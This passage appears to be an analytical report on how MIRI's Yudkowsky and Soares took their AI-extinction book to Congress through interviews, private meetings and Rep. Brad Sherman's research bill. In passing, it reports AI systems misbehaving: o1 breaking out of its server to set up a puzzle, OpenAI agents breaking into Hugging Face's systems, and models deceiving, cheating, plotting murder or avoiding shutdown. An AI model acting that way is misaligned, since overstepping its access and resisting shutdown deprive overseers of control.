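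Someone who had seen what happens to books given to congressional offices was less impressed, replying that many end up in charity shops or in the small street-side boxes where neighbours leave books for one another. They had one at home by a senior figure at Microsoft, with the letter to the congressman still inside. They did not advise MIRI against giving out books, and acknowledged that the custom might have lasted because it sometimes works. The anecdote probably exaggerates the waste, because copies that aides read and keep do not turn up in charity shops.

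Campaigners against nuclear weapons had delivered a book to Congress in person that spring. Ploughshares' *The Nuclear Threat Reduction Community Delivers* (2025) describes how the foundation and nearly 30 partners from more than ten organisations went to Capitol Hill in March to distribute signed copies of Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to every member of Congress. Ploughshares said it had never coordinated a similar day of action. Jacobsen's book, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, describes how civilisation could end and is written for people with no technical training. Delivering it in person at least gave the campaigners a chance to speak to someone in each office, which mailing it would not have done. It also took dozens of people, and MIRI is a small organisation based on the other side of the country.

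## Television, radio and press appearances during the launch

Interviews gave Yudkowsky and Soares a way to reach Congress without an invitation from an office. Members and their aides follow political news as part of their jobs, so some of them might see a segment on CNN or hear one on the way to work. Viewers might also be alarmed enough to write to their representatives, whose staff keep track of what constituents contact them about. Either effect would be hard to see unless a member mentioned an interview in public, because offices seldom publish those records and nobody records what aides watch.

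### Who appeared, and when

The authors began their launch appearances on publication day, 16 September 2025, as joint guests of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025) covers how soon superintelligence might arrive, why many prominent people in technology doubt the danger, and how to avoid a catastrophe.

On Saturday 20 September, MIRI posted that Yudkowsky and Soares had appeared live on CNN, ABC News Live (the network's streaming channel) and Steve Bannon's *War Room* "in the last couple of days", which puts all three interviews at roughly 18 to 20 September. MIRI didn't give the exact days or make clear whether both men took part in each interview.

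The New York Times had by then run a profile, mainly of Yudkowsky, by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, which Transformer quoted on 19 September. Roose praised the authors' candour without saying he agreed with them. He wrote that their "brand of doomsaying isn't popular these days", but that they might deserve some credit for "putting their cards on the table" when so much talk about AI was evasive.

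Soares gave most of the later interviews. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reported on him for NPR on 24 September. In October he talked to the CNN host Michael Smerconish twice. The first interview, on the podcast Book Club with Michael Smerconish (2025), came out on 15 October and covered why unplugging a dangerous AI might not work. The second aired on CNN's *Smerconish* (2025) on the morning of Saturday 18 October. A clip summary, SouthGATV's *‘There are many ways AI can kill us’*, confirms that Soares was the guest.

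Soares appeared on CBS on 29 October. The listing for that day's edition of *The Takeout with Major Garrett*, CBS News' *10/29* (2025), mentions both the book and President Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, whose agreement any halt would need. The clip's page, CBS News' *New book argues superhuman AI puts humans on path to extinction*, names Soares as the guest but doesn't mention China. He was still giving long interviews at the end of the year, including one of nearly 50 minutes on Texas public television, KERA's *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025), on 17 December.

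The main exception was *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast popular with people who work in politics. Yudkowsky was the guest, and the show introduced him as a pioneer whose warnings had influenced many people who then went to work for AI companies. The interview was out by December, when MIRI listed it among the authors' appearances.

### War Room and The American Conservative

Bannon was chief strategist in Trump's first White House and now hosts a political show for the president's populist supporters. When Inskeep visited his home studio in Washington in January 2025, Bannon was finishing a two-hour morning video stream (Inskeep, 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*). Of all the launch interviews, the one on Bannon's show had the clearest route to Republican offices, because its viewers are the voters many Republican members fear losing in a primary.

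The timing also helped. Politico reported that week that technology sceptics among Trump's supporters were clashing with him and his Silicon Valley allies, and a book accusing AI companies of risking everyone's lives suited the sceptics. Bannon told viewers that he wanted to bring on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He called their work "a must read for every person in this nation" and a "landmark book", and said everyone should get it.

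These quotations come from MIRI, which posted them with a link to the episode. No published transcript is known, and the lines MIRI chose are all praise. They don't show what the authors asked of Bannon's audience, whether he challenged them, or what he thought of the halt agreement. He would have had good reasons to object to it, since the draft treaty's international inspectors and 15-state council would have been hard to justify to an audience that votes for "America First". Bannon could recommend the warning without accepting those provisions, much as several of the retired security officials had done.

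In The American Conservative's *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI*, staff members Harrison Berger and Joseph Addington interview Soares. The interview is undated, but the magazine called the book new, so it probably took place in autumn 2025. It is unknown whether it came before or after *War Room*. According to the magazine's summary, Soares said that the leading companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at every mental task, and that this "likely ends humanity", which is slightly milder than the book's title. The summary doesn't mention a treaty or anything else Soares wanted from government.

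No Republican office is known to have responded to either interview. The closest possible response was Nancy Mace's question about the singularity at a House subcommittee that same week, though nothing connects it to the book, and she had asked it by 19 September, quite possibly before the authors appeared on *War Room*. The two members with the best-documented later dealings with the authors are Brad Sherman, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

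Bannon stayed interested in AI. A year later, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported on a conference that featured both Sanders and Bannon. The professor, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Bannon may have helped make it respectable for Republicans to worry about superintelligence, but that would be a slow effect with several causes, and his recommendation of one book in September 2025 is weak evidence for it.

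### What was left of the argument on NPR

Soares spoke briefly in the NPR report, which also included a lobbyist, an economist, two students and the founder of an AI service that swiped through a dating app for its users. Kaste reduced the alignment problem to the single question of how the builders of something smarter than us would keep it on our side. He did not discuss why training might give an AI the wrong goals, although critics dispute that part of the argument most.

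Soares repeated his comparison with a car heading for a cliff. He said he wouldn't call his subject "AI safety" because safety is for seat belts. Kaste then explained the cliff as a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, faster and faster, until humans become first spectators and then obstacles. This explanation is vivid and easy to follow, but according to MIRI's Max Harms, the book deliberately makes its case without the feedback loop. A Senate aide who knew the case only from the radio could have rejected it because of the feedback loop alone.

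NPR's broadcast covered the remedy in even less detail. Kaste said the authors were begging humanity "to slam on the brakes", and he mentioned government only as something that might help a booming industry restrain itself. The broadcast included nothing about a treaty or chip monitoring, and in the passages NPR used, Soares asked nothing specific of lawmakers or listeners.

That omission left listeners without the authors' answer to a problem raised by the economist, James Miller of Smith College. Miller described how a company head who suspects that superintelligence will kill everyone might still build it, reasoning that stopping saves almost nothing if a rival will build it a couple of weeks later anyway. The United States can reason the same way about China. The authors' answer is to bind all the rivals at once. Miller takes the danger seriously. He has put off risky brain surgery because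 he expects superhuman AI either to end civilisation within a few years or to offer him a safer treatment. He still thought government restrictions unlikely.

Kaste also included people who think the fear is misplaced. Some critics say that present training methods can't produce even human-level intelligence. Others say the doomers make AI look more powerful than it is, and a writer in The Atlantic had called the authors "useful idiots" for doing so. A student in Berkeley's AI safety club was more worried that students let AI do their thinking for them. Kaste ended with the possibility that Soares is wrong, and Soares said he would love to be.

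The report quoted one person from Washington, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying organisation. He called the conversation there "still very, very early", but saw some interest in measuring the risks and in working out what warning sign would justify "something as drastic as a pause". That was encouraging for people who want Congress to pay attention to AI, but less so for Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that waiting for a warning sign is a mistake.

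### A caller asks about legislation

Soares had more time to speak on WNYC, New York's public radio station, where Tiffany Hansen was filling in for Brian Lehrer. WNYC's *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer* is undated, but Hansen quoted an essay Sam Altman had published "in June", so the interview took place in the second half of 2025. She first asked whether Soares minded being called a doomer. He said he would distinguish the people bringing the doom from the people pointing it out. He then explained the book's argument in a few plain sentences before Hansen took the first call.

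Marcia, a listener from Brooklyn who had left programming decades earlier because she disliked where it was heading, asked what legislation might prevent an AI takeover. Hansen then asked Soares what legislators should be doing. Soares answered that the problem was worldwide and that "what we need is an international ban on the rush towards superintelligence." He said people could keep self-driving cars and medical AI.

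Soares's answer was faithful to the book, but it gave Marcia little to take to her representative, because a member of Congress can't enact an international ban. He could have mentioned hearings, a resolution calling for talks with China, or money for tracking chips, or suggested that she phone her member's office, but he didn't, and Hansen moved on to another caller. MIRI had the same difficulty when members of Congress asked it for legislative proposals. Its representatives could describe the policy they ultimately wanted much better than the first measure Congress should vote on.

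Hansen pressed Soares on whether the danger was real, saying the customer service chatbots she had tried were "pretty bad". Soares replied that few people had expected computers to hold a conversation this soon, and that whatever made chatbots appear out of nowhere could produce something else tomorrow or in another five years. He compared this with monkeys and humans, saying the biological difference between them was modest but crossed a threshold somewhere.

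Hansen asked whether that uncertainty could be reassuring. Soares agreed that much of the hope comes from uncertainty, but said that a world in which people are "happy and healthy and free" is a narrow target and that nobody knows how to aim an AI at it. His answer condenses the book's claim about goals. A sceptic could object as Kelsey Piper did, since training does make some behaviour reliable.

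Another caller, Edmund from Westchester, doubted that AI could infer anything beyond what people had already put into it. Soares said that companies now also train AI on solving puzzles, and described a case where programmers had failed to set up a puzzle properly for OpenAI's o1 model. By his account, the model broke out of the server it was on, set up the puzzle itself and solved it, though nobody had trained it to do that or known it was possible. This only partly answers Edmund, because finding a route the programmers hadn't expected is far from discovering things that no human could.

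Hansen recalled the panic about human cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Soares said those warnings had been useful because humanity had backed off from cloning, as it had from nuclear war and from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A listener texted that a world unable to cooperate on climate change or war would hardly manage it on AI. Soares thought this case was different because many people in Silicon Valley know they are gambling with their lives, while "people in DC don't know that yet". He thought they might change course once they understood. He had said in his Carnegie interview that some officials were already frightened, so he presumably meant Washington as a whole. He added that if governments still couldn't agree on a treaty, frightened leaders might buy time by sabotaging one another's AI projects.

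When she asked Hansen how two talking computers were going to kill her, he listed robots, a manufactured virus and new kinds of biotechnology, then resorted to the book's chess comparison. He never said whether he had persuaded her.

### Sales, audiences and Congress

The publicity sold books. On 24 September, MIRI posted that the book had reached seventh on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list. In October, MIRI reported that Whoopi Goldberg had recommended it on *The View*, a daytime talk show. Most of the show's viewers would never come across a MIRI paper. Bestseller lists rank books against each other in a given week, so they don't show how many copies were sold, and there are no known audience figures for any of these interviews.

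Even good audience figures would not show who in Congress was watching. Smerconish opened his 18 October programme with Eric Trump, who was promoting his own book, and said he hoped the president was watching. Powerful people do sometimes watch such programmes, but no member of Congress is known to have cited any of the authors' launch interviews in a speech, hearing or statement.

According to Soares, members of Congress who praised the book privately were afraid to do so publicly, which would explain some of this silence. That fear explains less of the silence about broadcasts than about private meetings, because a member can mention something they saw on CNN without endorsing it. MIRI wrote in its December newsletter that it was spending more and more time talking to policymakers in Washington, but it did not attribute any of those conversations to a broadcast.

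No congressional office is known to have reported letters or calls about the book, and people who phoned about AI that autumn might as easily have been concerned about chatbots and teenagers, or about their jobs. Soares later discussed recent AI hacks on a progressive news podcast on 4 September 2026. The notes to Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026) gave listeners a link to the book and, on the next line, the phone number for Congress.

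## Private meetings with members of Congress and their staff

In its fundraising appeal of 1 December 2025, MIRI (2025) wrote that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking", and that its conversations with policymakers "feel meaningfully more productive today than they did a year ago". In its newsletter that month, MIRI said it was spending "an increasing amount of time" talking to policymakers in Washington.

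MIRI did not claim that any of this had changed policy. It wrote, "It remains to be seen how much this translates into action," and thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. The term "policymakers" can include agency officials as well as people in Congress, and a member of Congress who values the book does not necessarily want a halt agreement.

### Who held the meetings, and what they could offer

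Bourgon, Soares and the researchers on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, did most of the talking to policymakers and national security professionals. MIRI did not list Yudkowsky among them, although he is better known than Soares, his co-author. MIRI wanted more spokespeople and more staff with policy experience, and had just hired Brian Abeyta, formerly the Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, for the governance team.

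These people could explain the extinction argument to an aide and describe in detail how inspectors might monitor chips. The governance team also sends comments to government bodies that ask for them. MIRI reported, without naming anyone, that people in government and at think tanks found the team's papers useful and that some called them "top-of-its-class".

MIRI had less to offer an aide who wanted a bill. Three months after the launch, it was only starting work on the American legislation that might lead to a halt. In the appeal, MIRI said it needed to turn its research into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians, and it listed questions its governance team still had to answer. These included what a government could do today given different levels of political will, what Congress should legislate first if it wanted to monitor chips, and which law would require tamper-proof checks on how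 people use them.

That was a handicap in a short meeting. One advocate who had talked to congressional staff about AI risk reported that many of them asked for draft legislation. Someone else who had tried AI policy work in Washington said that aides get annoyed when visitors bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to think of the solution. Leticia García Martínez met a similar reaction in London, where she briefs politicians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that a parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since tried to bring up practical next steps earlier.

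MIRI does not appear to have published what it asks congressional offices for in private. Given its public position, its main request is almost certainly an international halt, and it may also ask for smaller measures discussed in its papers, such as tracking where AI chips are. It is unclear whether Bourgon and Soares pressed members for any of these or mostly answered questions.

### How far to trust MIRI's account

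MIRI was asking for money, so it had a reason to present the meetings favourably. It told donors that its work with policymakers was "paying dividends" and that a larger team could do much more. It gave no names, numbers or dates. Readers can't tell whether "various" meant three members or thirty, and members couldn't correct the account unless they knew it referred to them.

It also matters which members they were. A committee chair can decide whether a bill gets a hearing, while a junior member of the minority party can do little more for a bill than sponsor it. The person who had tried AI policy work in Washington argued that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit. If so, a small organisation with few connections would tend to get praise from members who can't do much to help it.

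In June, Bourgon said that members of Congress had privately praised the manuscript, and on the book's website MIRI mentioned members of both chambers who had asked for legislative ideas. Those statements and MIRI's statement in December could all be about the same few people, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) warned other campaigners that lawmakers and their staff are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. She judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as supporting a campaign, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. She was writing about British politicians, but American lawmakers and staff have the same reasons to be polite. By her test, MIRI had little evidence in December 2025 that its meetings had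 worked, because the members had praised the book only in private, which committed them to nothing.

Offices' wish for privacy explains why MIRI withheld their names, but MIRI could still have told donors how many offices it had visited, how often the member was in the room and how many offices asked for a second meeting, without identifying anyone. In an online discussion of the appeal, one reader asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs over several years. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that the organisation wanted to be free to try unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one, and that donors who preferred to pay for a known product should give it less. That may be a sensible way to run MIRI, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the meetings. MIRI may not have had much better information itself, since it said it still needed someone on staff to measure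 which of its arguments and communications were working.

There are also reasons to believe MIRI. It volunteered the caution about action, which it could easily have left out of a request for money. Public events soon made its access to Congress more credible. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2026) reported that Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting, and that Representative Brad Sherman had referred to the book when he announced a bill. Sanders and Sherman were not necessarily among the "various" members MIRI mentioned in December.

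If the conversations did improve during 2025, the book may not be the only reason. MIRI now had a draft agreement to show people, which it had lacked a year earlier. ControlAI had begun briefing congressional offices in the middle of the year, so some of the people MIRI met may already have heard much the same argument. The forum post *Today might be my last birthday*, whose author had once thought governments hopeless on this subject, says that endorsements of the book by important people make it easier to get attention in government. It also credits the statement in which hundreds of scientists called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

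### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that had shut down by the time the book came out, published much more about its work. It counted more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It also held eight Capitol Hill briefings, on subjects such as cybersecurity and AI's effects on education and jobs, and reported that these reached over 150 staffers. The meeting count presumably includes repeat meetings with the same office, so it doesn't show how many of the 535 voting members' offices the center met with.

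Congressional offices accepted the center's edits to three draft bills. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in publicly available press releases. Its staff thought they recognised their own phrasing in a letter to the heads of AI companies from Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the center had endorsed. The letter is weaker evidence of the center's influence, because people who worry about the same risks tend to use the same phrases.

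A former staff member nevertheless concluded that nobody really knew whether the work had made a difference. The center's main goal was a law requiring independent audits and licences for the most powerful AI systems, and Congress didn't pass one. Executive director Jason Green-Lowe's account of the center's achievements was also a funding appeal, in which he warned that the center would have to close if it did not find more money within 30 days. Although it had counted hundreds of meetings, the center did not persuade enough funders to keep it open. Hiring mistakes also contributed to its closure.

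Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional aide has perhaps 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he is roughly right, a single conversation with Soares could take up all of that time. It would also have to start with the basics. An American advocate quoted by García Martínez met with at least five offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, the advocate met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model to see how it works. These accounts give the month and the topic, and in one case a committee, without identifying any office, and MIRI could have described its own meetings in the same way.

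### ControlAI's briefings in London and Washington

The 70 lawmakers in the title of García Martínez's first post were UK parliamentarians. She briefed more than 70 of them between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings were with staff, so the two totals aren't comparable.

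ControlAI's British campaign had a result that outsiders could check, because it asked each lawmaker to support a written statement. The statement cited experts' warnings about extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. About 25 of the lawmakers García Martínez met in the first period agreed, or one in three. By February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters, a fourfold increase, while the number of briefings had only doubled. García Martínez explains that once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed up, they began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote in. She also credits deepfakes and the speed of AI development with making the subject feel more immediate.

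ControlAI's supporters in Parliament are public, so other people can follow what they do next. The forum assessment *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* identifies two of them, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, among 11 MPs behind an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared. The members of Congress who praised the book to MIRI did so privately, so other people can't follow their later actions in the same way.

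The British results lend some support to Soares's belief that politicians respond well to blunt warnings. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some politicians did. However, the statement asked only for regulation, which is much easier to support than the halt agreement. ControlAI argued for a prohibition later, once lawmakers understood the problem better, whereas MIRI starts its public argument with the halt. By December 2025, some MPs were calling for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles.

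ControlAI is much vaguer about the United States. Its page on that work gives the total since mid-2025 as "over 100 members of Congress and staff" in one place and more than 100 briefings in another. These counts can differ because people can attend a briefing together or attend more than one. ControlAI doesn't separate members from aides or report how many of them agreed with it. It also counts more than 195,000 messages that constituents sent to elected officials with its help, which shows how active its supporters are but not what lawmakers think.

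*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, names ControlAI among the organisations supporting a proposal to let regulators slow down, suspend or shut off dangerous AI systems. That support does not show whether ControlAI's briefings had anything to do with the bill, because groups often endorse bills they had no part in writing.

Two organisations can also claim the same success. Andrea Miotti wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's work had led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, and listed Bourgon among the witnesses. MIRI cited Bourgon's testimony to its own donors as an example of its governance work. Both accounts may be true, but a donor who added up the two groups' achievements would count that testimony twice. Bourgon's testimony is on the official record, but what persuaded the Canadian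 committee to take up the subject is as hard to establish as what happens in a private meeting in Washington.

### Soares's meeting with six members

Soares gave the most specific description of a private meeting in an interview with Matt Stieb of Intelligencer, New York magazine's news site. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the passage. Soares had arranged to see one representative in Washington on a Tuesday, apparently in September 2026. Other members kept stopping by, so the group took a conference room and left the door open. He thought about six members came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left and what they should do.

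This is better evidence than the statement in the fundraising appeal, because it includes a rough number, a setting and some of what people said. It is still Soares's own account, and he named none of the members. It also casts some doubt on MIRI's optimism the year before. Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention, and that this seemed to be the "first time that they were asking those questions". If he was right, these six had not previously asked how urgent the danger was, despite a year of publicity and meetings. Other members may have been further along.

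Two events that summer probably did more to raise attendance. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the leading companies were building systems they wouldn't be able to control. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced the alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders that week. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, calling this "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had been sending people to congressional offices for years, but they may well not have reached most members.

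Lawmakers were also hearing from other specialists by then. Mowshowitz describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI whose witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One observer was impressed by how well most of the senators understood misalignment, and reported that one senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Readers can check that impression against the video of the hearing, but they have no such way to check accounts of Soares's private discussions.

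Mowshowitz wrote that the book had directly convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, of the danger of extinction, and that this helped Casar and others react once the news broke. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that Casar told a conference in Washington that September, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." At the time, he was preparing a bill with Sanders. The speech shows that Casar had come to a position close to the book's, which makes Mowshowitz's claim more plausible, but it doesn't show whether he was persuaded by the book, the break-in at Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation.

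## Brad Sherman, the January 2026 hearing and his research bill

Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat who represents the San Fernando Valley and much of the west side of Los Angeles, recommended the book in public, which the members of Congress who praised it to MIRI had been unwilling to do. In January 2026 he held up a copy during a congressional hearing, and in late February he announced a bill that his office says it developed with Soares's advice. But he had already been warning about machines smarter than people for about twenty years, so it is hard to tell what the book changed.

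### The hearing

MIRI mentioned the moment in its March newsletter without naming the committee. The best match is the 14 January hearing listed in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). The month and subject fit, and Rep. Brad Sherman's office says in *Working for a Peaceful World* that he has served on that committee for 27 years. But he also sits on the Financial Services Committee, so the match is only probable.

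A viewer posted a rough transcript of Sherman's remark online and warned that it might paraphrase him slightly. In that version, Sherman said the AI companies were "not really focused on the issue raised by this book, which I recommend", and that "the title tells it all".

If this was the 14 January hearing, nearly everyone else had come to discuss China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), the Republican chairman, Brian Mast, began by saying that the race would directly affect American military competitiveness, adding, "It is that black and white." Two of the three witnesses, Matt Pottinger and Jon Finer, were former deputy national security advisers. The third, Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, urged the committee to deny foreign adversaries the computing power that advanced AI needs. He then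 said he had copied this message word for word from the Trump administration.

Mast also argued that, because AI helps to improve other AI, whoever gets ahead will keep getting further ahead, and he took this as a reason to hurry. Sherman had warned about the same feedback loop in 2007. They disagree about whether the winning country would still control what it had built, and Sherman focused on that question when he announced his bill. He began his post by granting that whoever leads in AI may lead the century, then asked, "what if AI itself is in control?"

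No witness or colleague is known to have responded to Sherman's recommendation. House members usually get five minutes each at a hearing, including witnesses' answers, and his remark as transcribed was not a question. The lack of a known response is therefore little evidence of what the others in the room thought of the book.

People who already followed the subject were more excited. The viewer who posted the transcript called it a clear success for the book, because someone in power could hold it up and point to it. One reply cited Senator James Inhofe in 2015, presumably meaning the snowball he took to the Senate floor that year to cast doubt on global warming. The comparison has some merit, since a prop draws attention whether or not the argument behind it is good. Another person was inspired to have Anthropic's Claude research every member of Congress's views on highly capable AI.

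### A bill about AI with its own goals

Rep. Brad Sherman's office, in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, describes the subject of his bill as the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The bill does not concern people who misuse AI. It would authorise federal research grants and create a programme of the same name at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and other signs that they were setting their own goals, and look for ways to prevent this.

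Sherman's office argued that the government has to pay because nobody else will. It said society is spending trillions of dollars to make AI more powerful and almost nothing to stop it from acquiring ambitions, and that Silicon Valley billionaires have no interest in correcting this. It also said the little safety research that companies do mostly addresses milder, more immediate harms, such as risks to privacy.

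This is overstated. The office cited findings published in *Nature* that some AI models are capable of deception, cheating and even plotting murder in pursuit of a goal, so researchers were evidently studying the problem. Companies also have some commercial reason to prevent such behaviour, because customers don't want a product that deceives them. A more defensible claim would have been that this research is very small compared with the effort to build stronger systems. The point about incentives still holds in a weaker form, because a company that cuts corners can keep the profits while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe.

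To explain the danger, the office wrote that the last time a new level of intelligence appeared on the planet, our ancestors met the Neanderthals, and "it didn't work out well for Neanderthals". The comparison shows that a more intelligent species may displace another, but not why an AI would do so. Shakeel Hashim found the same gap in the book.

The office suggested spending "a few million" dollars on this defence, about what MIRI raised in its 2025 appeal. Federal grants on that scale could fund some useful studies, but they would be tiny compared with the trillions the office complained about.

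Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, had already introduced two bills to fund grants for research on safe AI, one in October 2023, almost two years before the book came out, and another in December 2025. Sherman's proposal differs mainly in its focus on AI systems that form their own goals.

### What became of it

It is unclear whether Sherman ever formally introduced the bill. A bill introduced in the House receives a number and goes to one or more committees, but no number, committee referral, full text, funding amount or cosponsor is known for this one. It is also missing from a public list of federal AI bills that runs to mid-May 2026 and has more than 100 entries from the current Congress. Such lists can miss a bill, but the missing entry and number together suggest that he had announced the bill without introducing it.

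If he did introduce it, it would probably go to the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists ten AI bills that the committee approved in June 2026, on subjects such as AI education, the reporting of flaws in AI systems and the energy use of data centres. Sherman's bill is not among them. Being in the minority party would not alone have kept his bill out, since the package included one by another Democrat, Sarah McBride of Delaware.

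On 18 June Sherman also drafted two amendments to what was probably the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass on their own.

The first, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), took the research bill's list of dangers almost word for word and asked Congress to declare that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research to control those dangers. It was a "sense of Congress" amendment, which expresses an opinion and has no legal force, and it would not have created a programme at NIST or provided any money. The amendment treated the companies as partners, although Sherman's office, in promoting the bill, had accused them of spending heavily to convince the public that AI is benign. The change was perhaps meant to make the amendment easier for other members to accept.

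The second, Sherman's other *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have widened a definition in the larger bill to cover AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control, or that showed signs of misalignment, of deceiving people in pursuit of "uncontrollable goals" or of avoiding shutdown. The definition would also have included "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy", alignment researchers' term for a system protecting itself because it can't complete its task once it is switched off.

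The vocabulary suggests that Sherman or someone advising him knew the technical literature. Soares could have been such an adviser, but nothing connects him to either amendment. The House is not known to have voted on them.

### What Soares contributed

Sherman's office wrote that the risk "is summarized by the title" of the book and that it had developed the bill "in consultation with" Soares. This is the most direct evidence that either author had a part in a proposed federal law. It is also stronger than most evidence about the authors' private contacts, because the claim came from the congressional office rather than MIRI. Naming a bestselling author may give a politician some authority, but it also exposed Sherman to the "doomer" label that opponents were using against much milder proposals.

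MIRI told its readers that Sherman's announcement referred to the book, but it did not mention that Soares had been consulted. It may have been following its usual discretion about congressional offices, although Sherman's office had already made Soares's role public. Or his contribution may have been small, since "consultation" could mean anything from weeks of work on the text to a single phone call about a finished draft.

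Neither side is known to have said when they first spoke. They must have spoken before Sherman's office published its description of the bill, which is undated but appears to go with his post in late February. Soares was in Washington for the bookshop talk on 26 September and could have visited Sherman then, but there is no evidence that he did. They could also have been in touch earlier, when MIRI was showing the manuscript to members of Congress, or only after the hearing on 14 January, since the roughly six weeks between the hearing and the announcement were long enough to draft a short research bill.

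The office's description of the bill includes none of the first steps that MIRI's governance team had proposed for the US government, such as tracking AI chips. This is some evidence that MIRI had little influence on the bill's contents, whether or not Soares asked Sherman to include any of those steps.

The emphasis on self-awareness also seems to be Sherman's own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI only has to steer persistently towards some outcome to be dangerous. They do not claim that it has to be self-aware, and a programme that watched for self-awareness alone could miss such a system. The bill's final category, AI "otherwise establishing its own goals and objectives", is much closer to their concern. Soares probably advised on a bill that Sherman already wanted to write, though without a draft history this is a guess.

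### Sherman's earlier warnings

In a 2007 speech, Sherman called "engineered intelligence" an issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He meant minds beyond the human level, whether computer engineers or bioengineers created them. He said that experts testifying to the House Science Committee had agreed that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or around 2032. People would then use intelligent computers to design still more intelligent ones. He didn't know whether the result would resemble HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, or Data, the well-meaning android in *Star Trek*, or both.

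He also answered people who thought a malevolent computer would be harmless as long as it stayed in its box, predicting that some human would give it hands "in return for a good stock tip". His reply anticipates a standard point in the extinction argument, that an AI without a body can still act in the world by persuading or paying people.

Rep. Brad Sherman had spoken about AI before his 2007 speech. In *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), his office traces his interest to a UCLA commencement address, which would have been in 2005. He spoke to UCLA's graduates about AI again on 14 June 2026, four days before he drafted his amendments.

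Yudkowsky and Soares therefore did not introduce Sherman to the danger, but they gave him a well-known book to hold up, a title that put his warning into six words and, in Soares, a specialist he could consult. These may have helped him to act. The bill came five months after the book, and its description cites the book. But the description also cites the findings in *Nature* and Sam Altman's forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, and either could have prompted him to act without the book. A participant in an online discussion of the hearing said that several organisations worried about extinction had been in contact with Sherman's office in recent years, but did not name them.

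Sherman had been speaking publicly about the subject for two decades, long before it was fashionable, so he was not one of the privately worried officials whom Soares hoped to embolden.

Others in that discussion were astonished to learn of the 2007 speech, and one asked how Sherman could have been in Congress all that time without people in the field hearing of him. Another replied that they had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody was getting to know members of Congress and finding out who already cared. A third thought that, until about 2020, too few people had been working on the problem to do everything. The book may have done more to connect Sherman with people who shared his fears than to change his mind. That would still help MIRI, which had few allies in office willing to be named.

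### Research or a halt

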